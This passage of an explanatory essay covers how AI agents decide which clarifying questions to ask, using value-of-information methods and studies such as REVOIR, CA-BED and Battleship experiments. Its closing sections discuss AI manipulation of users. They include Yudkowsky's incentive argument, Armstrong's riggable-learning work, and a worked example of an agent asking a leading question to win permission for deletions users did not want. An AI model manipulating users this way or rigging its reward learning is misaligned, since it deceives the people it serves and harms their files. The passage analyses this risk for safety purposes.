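| "Is it B?" | 0.811 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "Is it C?" | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| "Is it D?" | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0 |

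"Is it B?" and "Should I delete anything?" yield the same information. But after a yes to "Is it B?", the agent renames the files instead of sorting them, which raises the reward from 0 to 1 for a quarter of people. After a yes to the deletion question, it still doesn't know which files to delete. Guessing would average 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 10 = −4.5, so it does better by taking a harmless action with a reward of 0. After a no, it sorts the files, as it would have done anyway. Neither answer leads to a better action, so the deletion question is worth nothing on its own. "Is it C?" is worth more, even though it yields a third less information.

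Apart from the burden of answering, a question can't have a negative value, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this, assuming the agent's probabilities are right and it can choose from the same actions before and after the answer. A language model that drafts new actions after each answer violates the second assumption, since the new drafts may be worse. Drafting K actions and keeping the best reduces this risk. If each draft independently has at least a 1 − δ chance of being close to the best possible action, the chance that none of them is close is at most δᴷ.

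They also show that expected information gain is a special case of value of information. Suppose the agent's only job is to state a probability for each meaning, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. Its expected reward is then minus the entropy of those probabilities, so the value of a question is the entropy it is expected to remove. This reward suits someone who wants knowledge for its own sake, but it ignores that a wrong deletion does more harm than a wrong subfolder.

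### Looking only one question ahead

The deletion question is worthless only if the agent must act on its answer alone. If the person will answer two questions, an agent that asks this one first can always identify the right meaning after the second, so it earns 1. The table compares this plan with two greedy policies.

| How the agent chooses | First question | Second question, if needed | Expected reward |
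|---|---|---|---|
| Most information now | "Is it A?" | "Is it B?" | 0.75 |
| Most value now | "Is it A?" | "Is it C?" | 0.875 |
| Best plan for two questions | "Should I delete anything?" | "Is it C?" after a yes, "Is it A?" after a no | 1 |

After a no to "Is it A?", asking about renaming gives a full bit of information. But renaming is already the agent's best guess, so a yes wouldn't change what it does, and after a no it still couldn't delete safely. Choosing by value avoids this unhelpful question, because a yes to "Is it C?" makes a deletion safe. Choosing by value still does worse than the best plan, because it gives the deletion question a score of zero at the start, never asks it, and so fails the one person in eight who wants old files deleted.

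This short-sightedness matters most when the number of questions is limited. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 and the person will answer as many as necessary, the agent that chooses by value also becomes certain of the meaning. If it starts with "Is it A?", it asks 1.875 questions on average, compared with the optimal 1.75.

Short-sightedness is also serious when no single question is worth its cost, as with the archive that the agent should delete only if two conditions hold. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, found a similar pattern in real preferences. They used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each person's top two as liked. A decision tree determined which kinds to ask about, and the system guessed the rest. When a question cost 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess, the answers did not pay for themselves until the third question,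 and four questions were best. An agent that followed this tree and checked only whether the next question was worth asking would have asked none. (The tree chose its questions by information gain, so a different first question might have paid off sooner.)

An agent could instead score pairs of questions. For the folder, it would try five follow-ups after each of the two answers to each of five opening questions, or 50 combinations. With 15 candidate questions, there are 450 combinations at every turn, which is slow if a language model has to estimate the value of each.

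### Ranking questions by how useful their answers are

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, were early to rank clarifying questions this way. They studied posts on three technical help forums. In their example, someone wants help configuring environment variables but gives too little detail. A helper could sensibly ask which version of Ubuntu they have. The make of their wifi card probably doesn't matter. Asking whether they run a particular version on a particular type of processor is too specific, because a no would rule out very little.

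Their score for a question is

Σ P(answer) × usefulness of the post with that answer added

with the sum running over the possible answers. This leaves out the value of acting now. That value is the same for every question, so the ranking doesn't need it, but without it the system can't tell whether even the best question is worth asking.

For each post, the system considers the questions people asked about the ten most similar posts in the data. One neural network predicts likely answers to those questions, and another rates how useful the post would be with each answer added. Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each paired with a real question and its answer, and trained both networks on about 62,000 of them. The second network learned to rate the real answer highly and answers from similar posts poorly. Its ratings therefore reflect what helpers usually ask and are told, which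 is only a rough guide to whether an answer helps solve the problem.

In a test on 500 posts, the method agreed with expert judgements better than simpler methods did. The experts often disagreed about which question was best, with an agreement score of only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.87 when one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other, so most posts probably had several questions of similar value.

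### When to stop asking

Once the agent has estimated each question's value, it can stop asking when no question's value outweighs the burden of asking it. With this rule, how sure the agent needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose only two meanings remain, and asking a question would settle which is right but reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. If the choice is between sorting and renaming, a mistake loses a reward of 1, so the agent should act once it is at least 90 per cent sure. If the more likely meaning is a deletion, a mistake loses that reward and adds a penalty of 10, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.1 per cent sure (0.1/11 is about 0.009). The 90 per cent threshold that suits the first case would therefore be dangerous for the deletion.

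*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this stopping rule with language models. The model estimates the probability of each meaning, predicts how a person who meant it would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer. In one test, the agent played twenty questions about animals, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and diagnosed patients, with a reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks.

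Two examples show how the rule adapts. In an animal game, the value-based agent stopped after about eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55 per cent sure. An agent that kept going until it was 90 per cent sure asked 17 questions and reached the same answer. In a diagnosis, that second agent stopped after nine questions, 90 per cent sure of irritable bowel syndrome, and was wrong. The value-based agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, and asked four more.

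Across these games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the value-based agent matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the competing methods for each task and each penalty for asking a question. The table shows how the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash changed with the penalty per question in the mixed test of animals and diagnoses. Scores are rewards minus the penalties for asking.

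| Cost per question | Value-based agent | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% sure |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% sure |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always ask five |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% sure |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask nothing |

The last row is a reason for caution about the rule, because the agent did worse than one that asks nothing. With accurate estimates, it would never do worse on average, because it could always choose not to ask. It must therefore have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. Diagnoses also carry the larger reward, so errors there would inflate the estimates most. Choosing the threshold by hand and getting reliable probabilities from a language model are both awkward.

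### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, applies the same principle to open-ended requests. Its name stands for "Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning". In their tests on ambiguous questions, each turn works as follows:

1. A language model writes five hypotheses about what the user wants. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the system turns the scores into probabilities.
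2. The model drafts a response and rates how well it would serve a user with each intent. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the answer that a user with that intent would give.
4. After each simulated answer, the system updates its probabilities, drafts a new response and rates it. The average rating is the value of acting after the question.
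5. The system subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. If the best question still beats acting now, it asks that question. Otherwise, it acts.

The user sets the penalty for length as a word allowance. For example, there might be no penalty for questions of up to 100 words and answers of up to 50, and a rising penalty for anything longer.

In one set of tests, an agent did cooking tasks in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples, and 56.0 per cent for new users. ReflectionDPO, a model trained to ask clarifying questions in these tasks, satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. Without any example profiles, REVOIR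 roughly matched that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

These figures come from the best of several ways of updating REVOIR's beliefs, and REVOIR differs from its rivals in other ways besides using value of information. The cleaner comparison is on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. On these questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REIGN, a variant with the same beliefs and costs that rewards certainty about the user's intent instead of a good response. Another variant asked questions until its entropy was low enough.

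With GPT-5.4-mini, both variants came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They kept asking questions to identify the intent after the answers had stopped improving the response. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word allowance, REIGN asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.536 out of 1, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553.

The possible gains in this test were small. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered at once and 0.619 when it had seen the correct answer. A simple prompt to reason and then either ask or answer scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR with a similar number of questions. Running that prompt 20 times and taking a majority vote on whether to ask scored 0.564, better than REVOIR at any setting, but the model had to generate more than three times as much text. REVOIR had the higher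 net score once more than 0.008 points of correctness were deducted per question for the burden on the user.

More reasoning did not help models given the simple prompt decide when to ask. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than considering whether they understood the question.

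### Acting and waiting for a correction

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a person wants is to act and see whether they object. REVOIR can account for this by including the expected reward after a correction in the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of its top hypothesis.

With Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word allowance, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions when simulated users could not correct a response. When they could, its questions and corrections totaled 3.9. Allowing corrections raised REIGN's total from 9.1 to 10.2, and the total for the variant with the entropy threshold from 3.9 to 11.9. With the smallest allowance, REVOIR's total also rose, from 1.9 to 2.2.

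Real people may correct an agent less often than these simulated users did. Volunteers who read the conversations would have accepted 10 of the 18 responses that the simulated user rejected. The approach also depends on mistakes being reversible. An agent that sorts a folder can put everything back if the person complains, but it may not be able to restore deleted files.

A response can also cover several meanings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered ambiguous questions by listing every version it could generate, including four different productions with a Santa. With more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring favoured this approach because it did not penalise length or facts about the other versions. Even so, a short list may well be less trouble for the user than a question. An agent can't cover every meaning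 of "tidy" this way, but it could show the user a preview of each option.

### Making use of the answers

The value of a question also depends on how well the agent uses the answer. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand and colleagues studied this with a two-player version of Battleship. The Captain has to sink four ships hidden on an 8×8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires a shot or asks a yes/no question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. The Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers the questions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding all the ship squares while wasting few shots.

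The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play the Captain on the same boards. They also replaced parts of the models' play with calculations over a large sample of boards that fitted what the Captain knew so far:

- **Questions:** the model proposes several, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- **Shots:** the program fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
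- **Asking or shooting:** the program estimates the chance that its next shot would hit if it asked the best question first. It multiplies this by 0.95, to favour acting sooner, and asks if the result is still higher than the chance of a hit now.

| Captain | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| With calculated questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
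| With calculated shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| With both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| With both and the ask-or-shoot rule | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Better questions alone hardly helped. For Llama-4-Scout, they nearly doubled the information gained per question, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, but raised the score by only 0.026, as the model still chose poor shots. When the program chose the shots instead, the same improvement in questions raised the score by 0.056. For GPT-4o, better questions added little whether the model or the program chose the shots.

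People scored 0.615 and asked 8.2 questions per game. A program that asked nothing and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.614. Its careful reasoning about hits and misses made up for the lack of questions. Adding well-chosen questions raised the same program's score to between 0.72 and 0.75. Human pairs who asked more questions also tended to score higher, although that may be because they were more careful players.

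With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout beat human players in 82 per cent of comparisons on the same boards, up from 8 per cent without them. It also beat GPT-5 in 67 per cent, at about a hundredth of the cost. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the calculations, so it may already reason in a similar way. Grand and colleagues found similar improvements in the game Guess Who?, where using calculations to choose questions and guesses raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30 to 72 per cent and GPT-4o's from 62 to 90.

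The ask-or-shoot rule added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the score. It mainly stopped the weaker models from using up their questions at the start, before it was clear which details would matter later. The experiment is little help in deciding when to stop asking, because it had no penalty for questions. Agents using the rule asked almost all 15, far more than someone who wants a folder tidied would put up with.

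### People with unusual wishes

An agent that maximises expected reward asks a question only if the answer helps enough people by enough to repay everyone's effort. Park and colleagues show that this can leave a minority badly served. In their model, each user has n yes/no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each preference differs from the group's usual one with probability p. The agent asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

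n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

With ten preferences and two groups of equal size, an agent that asks nothing gets half the preferences right on average, for a utility of 5. If p is 10 per cent, asking about one preference raises the average utility to 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group. If p is above one third, the answer reveals too little about the other nine preferences for the question to be worth asking.

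Suppose that one group contains 90 per cent of users and that nobody deviates from their group's tastes. One question would identify everyone's group and give every user a utility of 9. If the agent asks nothing and assumes that everyone belongs to the majority, the majority gets 10 and the minority gets 0, so the average is also 9. If people deviate from their group's tastes at all, asking nothing gives the higher average, so the agent never asks and the minority keeps getting results chosen for the majority.

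The folder agent has the same bias when it can ask only one question. Its best choices are "Is it A?" and "Is it B?". Either one lets it satisfy everyone who wants sorting or renaming, but nobody who wants files deleted.

A developer can correct for this by giving more weight to users who do badly. In the sushi data, a strong weighting raised the best number of questions from four to nine, and a stronger one to all ten. But more weight doesn't always mean more questions. In the two-group model with equal groups, the best number first rises with the weighting, then falls back to zero at the extreme where only the worst-off user counts. However many questions the agent asks, some user could still have the opposite of every preference it guesses, and the questions would only have wasted that user's time.

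## Wrong answers, unanswerable questions and influence on the person

People misread questions, answer in a hurry and change their minds. If one answer in ten is wrong, a yes/no question that splits the probability evenly yields 0.53 bits instead of 1. The other 0.47 bits are uncertainty about whether the person will answer wrongly.

If every question has this error rate, the folder questions keep their order. "Is it A?" yields 0.531 bits, "Is it B?" and the deletion question yield 0.412 each, and the other two yield 0.253 each. The order can change when some questions are easier to answer correctly. If only one person in 20 gets the deletion question wrong, it yields 0.562 bits and overtakes "Is it A?", although its split is less even.

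### Why a contrary answer should not delete a meaning

Suppose a person who wants files sorted misreads the question about sorting and says no. An agent that treats answers as certain rules out sorting. The person then truthfully says no to renaming and to removing duplicates, and the agent concludes by elimination that it should delete the old files.

An agent that allows for one wrong answer in ten lowers the probability of sorting from 50 to 10 per cent after the first no. After all three noes, it gives old files 56 per cent and sorting 25, so it still has a reason to check. If it asks "Should I delete anything?" and the person says no, sorting rises to 56 per cent and old files fall to 14. If it instead asks "Is it D?" (old files) and gets a fourth no, the person has rejected each meaning once, so the probabilities return to their starting values.

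The agent should be equally cautious about a yes. After one yes to "Is it C?", the probability that the person wants duplicates removed is only 56 per cent. With the earlier penalty of 10 for an unwanted deletion, acting on that yes has an expected reward of −3.8. A second, independent yes raises the probability to 92 per cent, which is just enough to make deleting worthwhile. To get an independent answer, the agent should show the person a list of the files instead of repeating the question.

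### Playing against a liar

Alfréd Rényi described a version of twenty questions in which some answers may be wrong in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam later rediscovered it. In Ulam's version there are a million objects and one of the answers may be false. The Rényi–Ulam problem is to find the smallest number of questions that is always enough to identify the object.

A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of questions needed when at most one answer is a lie. With q questions, each object can produce q + 1 different strings of answers: the truthful one, and one for each place where the lie could fall. Two objects can't share a string, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. So for 1,000,000 objects, 1,000,000 × (q + 1) can be at most 2^q, which requires at least 25 questions, compared with 20 when all answers are true. Asking every question twice, and a third time after a disagreement,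 can take 41.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, extended this to unequal probabilities. If up to k answers may be false, the best strategy takes roughly

H + k × Σ p × log₂ log₂(1/p)

questions on average. The double logarithm has a fairly simple explanation. Finding a meaning of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) questions, the lie could be in any of them, and working out which one takes the logarithm of that number. For a million equally likely objects and one lie, the formula gives 19.9 + 4.3 = 24.2, close to the limit of 25. Dagan and colleagues also get close to the best possible average using only questions of the form "Is it at or before this point on the list?"

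For four meanings, the approximation is too rough to be useful, but the counting argument still applies. To be certain despite one possible lie, the agent must be prepared to ask at least five questions about the folder, compared with two if every answer were true. Few people would tolerate that many questions, so the agent has to settle for being fairly sure.

### Questions for someone who makes random mistakes

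Most people who answer wrongly aren't trying to mislead anyone, and random mistakes are easier to deal with than lies placed where they do the most damage. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman studied random mistakes in 2012. Their questioner looks for a target on a line and tries to minimize expected entropy after a fixed number of questions. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) reports that they proved bisection is optimal when a yes and a no are equally likely to be wrong. In bisection, the questioner always asks which side of the median the target is on, the median being the point with half the probability on each side.

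Suppose the person wants files above a certain age deleted, and the agent thinks any limit from 0 to 100 days is equally likely. It asks whether the limit is above 50 days, and the person says yes. If one answer in ten is wrong, the agent now puts 90 per cent of the probability above 50 and keeps 10 per cent below. The new median is 72 days, so it asks about 72 next, whereas ordinary binary search would ask about 75. If the yes was a mistake, later answers will pull the median back below 50.

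Bisection is optimal here because the questioner can cut a line anywhere, although greedy policies like it can be suboptimal when answers are reliable. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) makes the same point about learning people's preferences from their choices. If the questioner can always construct a question with the ideal chance of each answer, every such question removes the same expected amount of entropy, whatever the person said before. Asking a different question first therefore can't make later questions more informative.

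This isn't possible in the folder example, because the probability is divided among only four possibilities. After a yes to "Is it A?", sorting has a probability of 90 per cent, so no question can split the probability evenly. The agent's best next question has an expected information of 0.21 bits, down from 0.53 for its opening question.

An agent working in a shared project folder may have several people to ask. If they all have the same target in mind and make independent mistakes, one round of questions can remove at most the sum of the entropy that each person's answer could remove alone, according to *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013). A colleague who is right nine times in ten contributes up to 0.53 bits, and one who is right eight times in ten contributes up to 0.28. Asking everyone at once works as well on average as asking one person at a time, even though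 the agent can adapt its later questions when it asks people in turn. The result doesn't apply if colleagues want different things done to the folder.

### CA-BED

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for language models that plans for ambiguous replies. At each turn, the model proposes three questions and, for each question and hypothesis, writes the probability of each answer as a number. The system then looks two steps further ahead, assuming it will always pick the best follow-up, and asks the question whose branch of the tree removes the most entropy on average. It stops when the probability of one hypothesis passes 80 per cent or the questions run out.

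CA-BED smooths each probability from the model by multiplying it by 0.7 and adding 0.3. An answer with probability 0 under some hypothesis therefore still counts for 0.3, while one with probability 1 counts for 1. In the folder example, a no to "Is it A?" would lower the probability of sorting from 50 to 23 per cent. This allows generously for error, about as much as assuming that 23 per cent of answers are wrong.

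The tests used a game of twenty questions with 111 possible targets and 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 both asked and answered the questions. Without a planning method to choose its questions, it succeeded in 57.7 per cent of the guessing games and 27.6 per cent of the mysteries. The table compares CA-BED with Uncertainty of Thoughts (UoT), an earlier planning method that deletes every hypothesis an answer contradicts.

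| Method | Guessing games won | Turns | Mysteries solved | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UoT | 60.4% | 7.2 | 29.0% | 2.7 |
| UoT with smoothing, stops at 80% | 90.1% | 12.8 | 33.0% | 5.3 |
| UoT with smoothing, stops only when certain | 89.2% | 19.8 | 41.0% | 10.0 |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 12.8 | 46.0% | 7.9 |

In the guessing games, smoothing alone raised UoT's success rate by 30 points and put it slightly ahead of CA-BED. So the main benefit there came from keeping hypotheses even after an answer contradicted them, and the finer probabilities had no visible benefit. With two other models asking the questions, CA-BED beat the smoothed UoT, but only by 4 and 7 points, within the margin of error.

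CA-BED's probabilities seem to help more in the mysteries, where a clue often fits several suspects to different degrees. But part of its 13-point lead over the smoothed UoT comes from asking more questions. When UoT used all ten turns, the gap shrank to 5 points.

CA-BED did worse than unguided questioning when Arnould and colleagues gave the finished dialogues to a stronger reasoning model and had it name the answer. That model solved 94.9 per cent of the mysteries from DeepSeek's unguided dialogues, but only 43.0 per cent from CA-BED's. The researchers suggest that unguided DeepSeek often asks directly about a specific suspect, which makes the answer easy to name once that suspect is confirmed. If that's right, DeepSeek was asking good enough questions without guidance and mostly failed to draw the conclusion.

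Arnould and colleagues also let CA-BED offer several answers instead of yes and no. In the guessing games this raised success to 89.2 per cent and cut the average length to 8.8 turns. In the mysteries it lowered success to 38.0 per cent, because the model often wrote overlapping answers. None of these tests involved people, and a language model probably makes different mistakes from a person in a hurry.

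### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions are too hard for almost anyone to answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. It starts by assuming that any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. To halve its uncertainty, it asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can see the difference between those speeds, so the answer is nearly random.

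The robot chose this question by *volume removal*, a popular method at the time. When there are two options, it gives a question the score

1 − P(first option)² − P(second option)²

where P is the overall chance that the person picks that option. The score is highest when the two are equally likely, so it rewards an even split and ignores why the split is even. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person two identical options gets a perfect score.

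Expected information gain excludes the uncertainty that would remain in the answer even if the agent knew the person's preference, so a question with two identical options scores zero. For the plate, suppose the odds of picking a speed grow by a factor of 2.7 for each metre per second closer it is to the person's favourite, as in Bıyık and colleagues' model of choice. Someone who prefers to go slowly then picks 4.9 over 5.1 metres per second only 55 per cent of the time, and the question yields 0.007 bits. Asking about 2 or 8 metres per second divides the range at the same point but yields 0.76 bits.

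Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing objects into baskets) and 12 in a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs of options that they couldn't tell apart with information gain, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from it. The groups were small, and volume removal is a weak baseline given its flaw. Information gain also needs a good model of what people find easy, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge as its main limit.

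Another remedy is to let people say they can't tell. In simulations with an "About Equal" option, the number of wrong answers to information-gain questions fell by more than half, from around three per simulated user to between one and two.

The folder agent could easily write a question that people don't understand, such as "Should I restructure the directory hierarchy?" instead of "Do you want the files sorted into subfolders?" If half of all people don't understand it and answer at random, the question yields 0.19 bits instead of 1, less than any other on the list. If those people can say "I don't know" instead, it yields 0.5 bits, because the agent then knows which answers to trust.

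Even an easy question can mislead the person about what the agent has understood. The most informative question is about whatever the agent is still unsure of, so it reveals little about what the agent has already worked out. Someone who asks for their files to be sorted, and is then asked about deleting duplicates, may think the agent has misunderstood the whole request. The agent can prevent this by stating what it believes before it asks: "I'm going to sort the files by project. Should I also remove duplicates?" This also lets the person correct a mistake that the agent wouldn't have asked about.

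### People who say yes to everything

Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a question regardless of its content *acquiescence*. An agent that collects yes answers is particularly exposed to it. To see how much damage it could do, suppose that one person in five says yes to every question and everyone else answers correctly.

Now only a no is completely reliable. The agent hears yes to "Is it D?" from 30 per cent of people, although only 12.5 per cent want their old files deleted. If it acts on every yes, 58 per cent of the deletions are mistakes.

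Wrong answers also distort the prior over questions that the estimator builds from yes answers. The table shows what happens if the agent assumes every yes is correct.

| Question | True yeses | Recorded yeses | Prior over questions without yes-saying | Prior with yes-saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | 50% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| "Is it B?" | 25% | 40% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| "Is it C?" | 12.5% | 30% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
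| "Is it D?" | 12.5% | 30% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | 25% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Wrong yeses raise the scores of questions about unlikely meanings the most. Even a question about something that nobody wants would get a yes from one person in five and a respectable score. If the agent discounts the yeses properly, the estimator underrates such questions instead. A yes to "Is it C?" then leaves slightly more entropy than before, 1.78 bits instead of 1.75, so the yes-weighted score falls below zero and the estimator gives the question no probability at all. The question still has an expected information gain of 0.25 bits, all of it from the noes.

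The prior over meanings also shifts towards whichever meaning the agent asks about first. If the agent always opens with "Is it A?" and records a yes as confirmation, it counts everyone who says yes regardless of the question as wanting sorting, and sorting's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If it always opened with "Is it D?", it would record 30 per cent of people as wanting old files deleted.

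An agent should limit the harm by wording its questions so that an automatic yes leads to the harmless action. "Should I delete anything?" and "Do you want to keep every file?" divide the meanings in the same way, but with these yes-sayers the first yields 0.43 bits and the second 0.54. The second is also safer, because only people who want a deletion say no to it, while three in eight of the yeses to the first come from people who want nothing deleted. One in five of the people who want something deleted will say yes to the second question and not get their deletion, but that is easy to put right later.

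Sincere answers can also depend on the order of questions. Asking "Should I make a backup first?" may make deleting feel safe, so more people agree to it afterwards. An agent that assumes each answer depends only on the meaning will mistake the increase for evidence about what people want. It could detect the effect by varying the order across dialogues and storing each answer with the questions that came before it.

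### Leading questions

So far the agent has affected people's answers by accident, but it may also have a reason to do so deliberately. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that unless its designers prevent it, an AI that takes instructions will expect more success when its user gives it easier ones, and so has an incentive to steer the user towards them. For instance, it might steer the user towards asking it to delete files rather than sort them, because deleting is quicker.

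Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a condition that is meant to remove such incentives. Armstrong's *Reward function learning* (2018) is about agents that have to learn what their goal is while they pursue it. A learning process is a rule that turns everything the agent has seen into a probability for each possible goal. Armstrong calls it *unriggable* if it has two properties:

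- **It is Bayesian.** The current probability of each goal equals the average of the probabilities that the agent expects to hold later.
- **It is independent of policy.** The same history leads to the same probabilities, whatever policy the agent was following.

His example is a robot that can either cook or wash. If its goal depends on which of two levers it pushes, the robot can choose its own goal, so the process is riggable. The process is unriggable if the robot's owner is in another room and already knows which task needs doing, because the robot can then only find out which one.

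A commenter on the post doubted that asking people questions would lead to manipulation, and proposed that an AI ask whichever questions have the highest value of information. Armstrong replied that this could be extremely manipulative. If some series of questions would probably end with the person apparently asking for a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure, the answers would be very valuable to the AI, so it would look for those questions.

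The commenter answered that a question has no value if the AI can already predict the answer. An AI that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect a series of questions to shift them in a particular direction on average, because if it expected that, it should have shifted them already. If it thinks people are very unlikely to want a lobotomy, it gains little by asking, but if it is unsure, it should ask. If it is confident and wrong, its beliefs were already mistaken before it considered any question.

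Armstrong replied that predictability is "the entire problem" if the AI treats the answer as an endorsement rather than as something it needs to know. He also pointed out that the commenter's requirement of no expected change was his own definition of unriggable. So the two agree about what a safe learner would look like, but disagree about whether an agent that asks people questions is one.

### Testing the two claims on the folder

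Suppose the agent can ask either "Should I delete anything?" or the leading question "You'd like me to clear out the clutter, wouldn't you?" Everyone answers the first question correctly. Everyone who wants a deletion says yes to the second, but so do 80 per cent of the people who don't want one.

If the agent treats a yes as evidence and knows how people respond to each wording, the commenter is right. Because 85 per cent of people say yes to the leading question, a yes raises the probability that the person wants something deleted only from 25 to 29 per cent, while a no lowers it to zero. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these probabilities still average 25 per cent. The leading question yields an expected 0.07 bits and the neutral one 0.81, so the agent should ask the neutral one.

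Suppose that a yes counts as permission. The agent's reward is 1 for a deletion that the person agreed to and 0.6 for sorting after a no, because sorting takes longer and sometimes fails. Its expected reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70 with the neutral question and 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94 with the leading question. It will therefore ask the leading question, and 60 per cent of all its users will agree to a deletion that they didn't want.

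Armstrong's condition detects the difference. The chance that the agent ends up with permission is 25 per cent under the first policy and 85 per cent under the second. If the agent's estimate starts at 25 per cent regardless of its plans, the agent can expect the estimate to rise under the second policy, so the process isn't Bayesian. If the estimate takes the planned question into account, the process is Bayesian but depends on the policy.

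The commenter's second safeguard was to build the AI so that the part that learns about people's values never predicts how its actions will affect their answers. Such an agent wouldn't plan to ask a leading question, but it also wouldn't discount the answer if it happened to ask one. If it assumed that everyone answers correctly, it would become certain about 85 per cent of people and be wrong about most of them. Training could also make leading wording more common, without any planning by the agent, if developers reward the agent whenever people say yes. An easy yes gained nothing with the simulated users of Deng and colleagues, because each had a fixed goal that the reward could refer to, but real people have no such recorded goal.

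### When the wish itself is not fixed

Treating an answer as evidence of what a person wants assumes that the person already wants something definite. Armstrong doubted this. He wrote that when an AI asks people about their preferences, it learns something, they learn something about themselves, and they also form new preferences. He thought these effects could not be cleanly separated, and that there was no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out what they want. Someone who has never thought about duplicates may start to want them gone because the agent mentioned them. The commenter agreed that people form new preferences in this way, but thought the AI could act on its best current guess and stay open to changes, without needing to forecast them.

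That is probably good enough for a folder, as long as the agent leaves the files recoverable. It is less reassuring when the agent's questions influence a decision that the person can't undo.

Being unriggable isn't enough either. Armstrong's *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant what to do, where the infant answers at random. If the robot adopts whichever answer it hears first, the process is unriggable, because the robot can't expect its beliefs to move in either direction. But the robot asks the infant, because the infant is nearer. Similarly, an agent tidying a shared folder would ask a colleague who didn't care instead of the owner if the colleague answered faster and the agent had to satisfy only the first person who replied.

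Armstrong therefore defined a stricter condition. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's probabilities express only its ignorance of facts it cannot affect, such as what the adult already wants. The infant example fails this condition. However, a rule of finding out what the adult wants and doing the opposite meets it, as does a rule that never learns anything, so meeting the condition doesn't show that an agent is learning the right thing. Armstrong also accepts that learning from human feedback will generally be riggable to some degree, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. He suggests measuring and limiting the rigging.

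Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. The pitfalls they list include deliberately manipulating the learning process and refusing to learn. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, which explains the results, an agent that can rig its learning process sometimes does best by taking actions certain to lose reward under every goal it might have. In effect, it gives up reward to get a goal that is easier to score well on.

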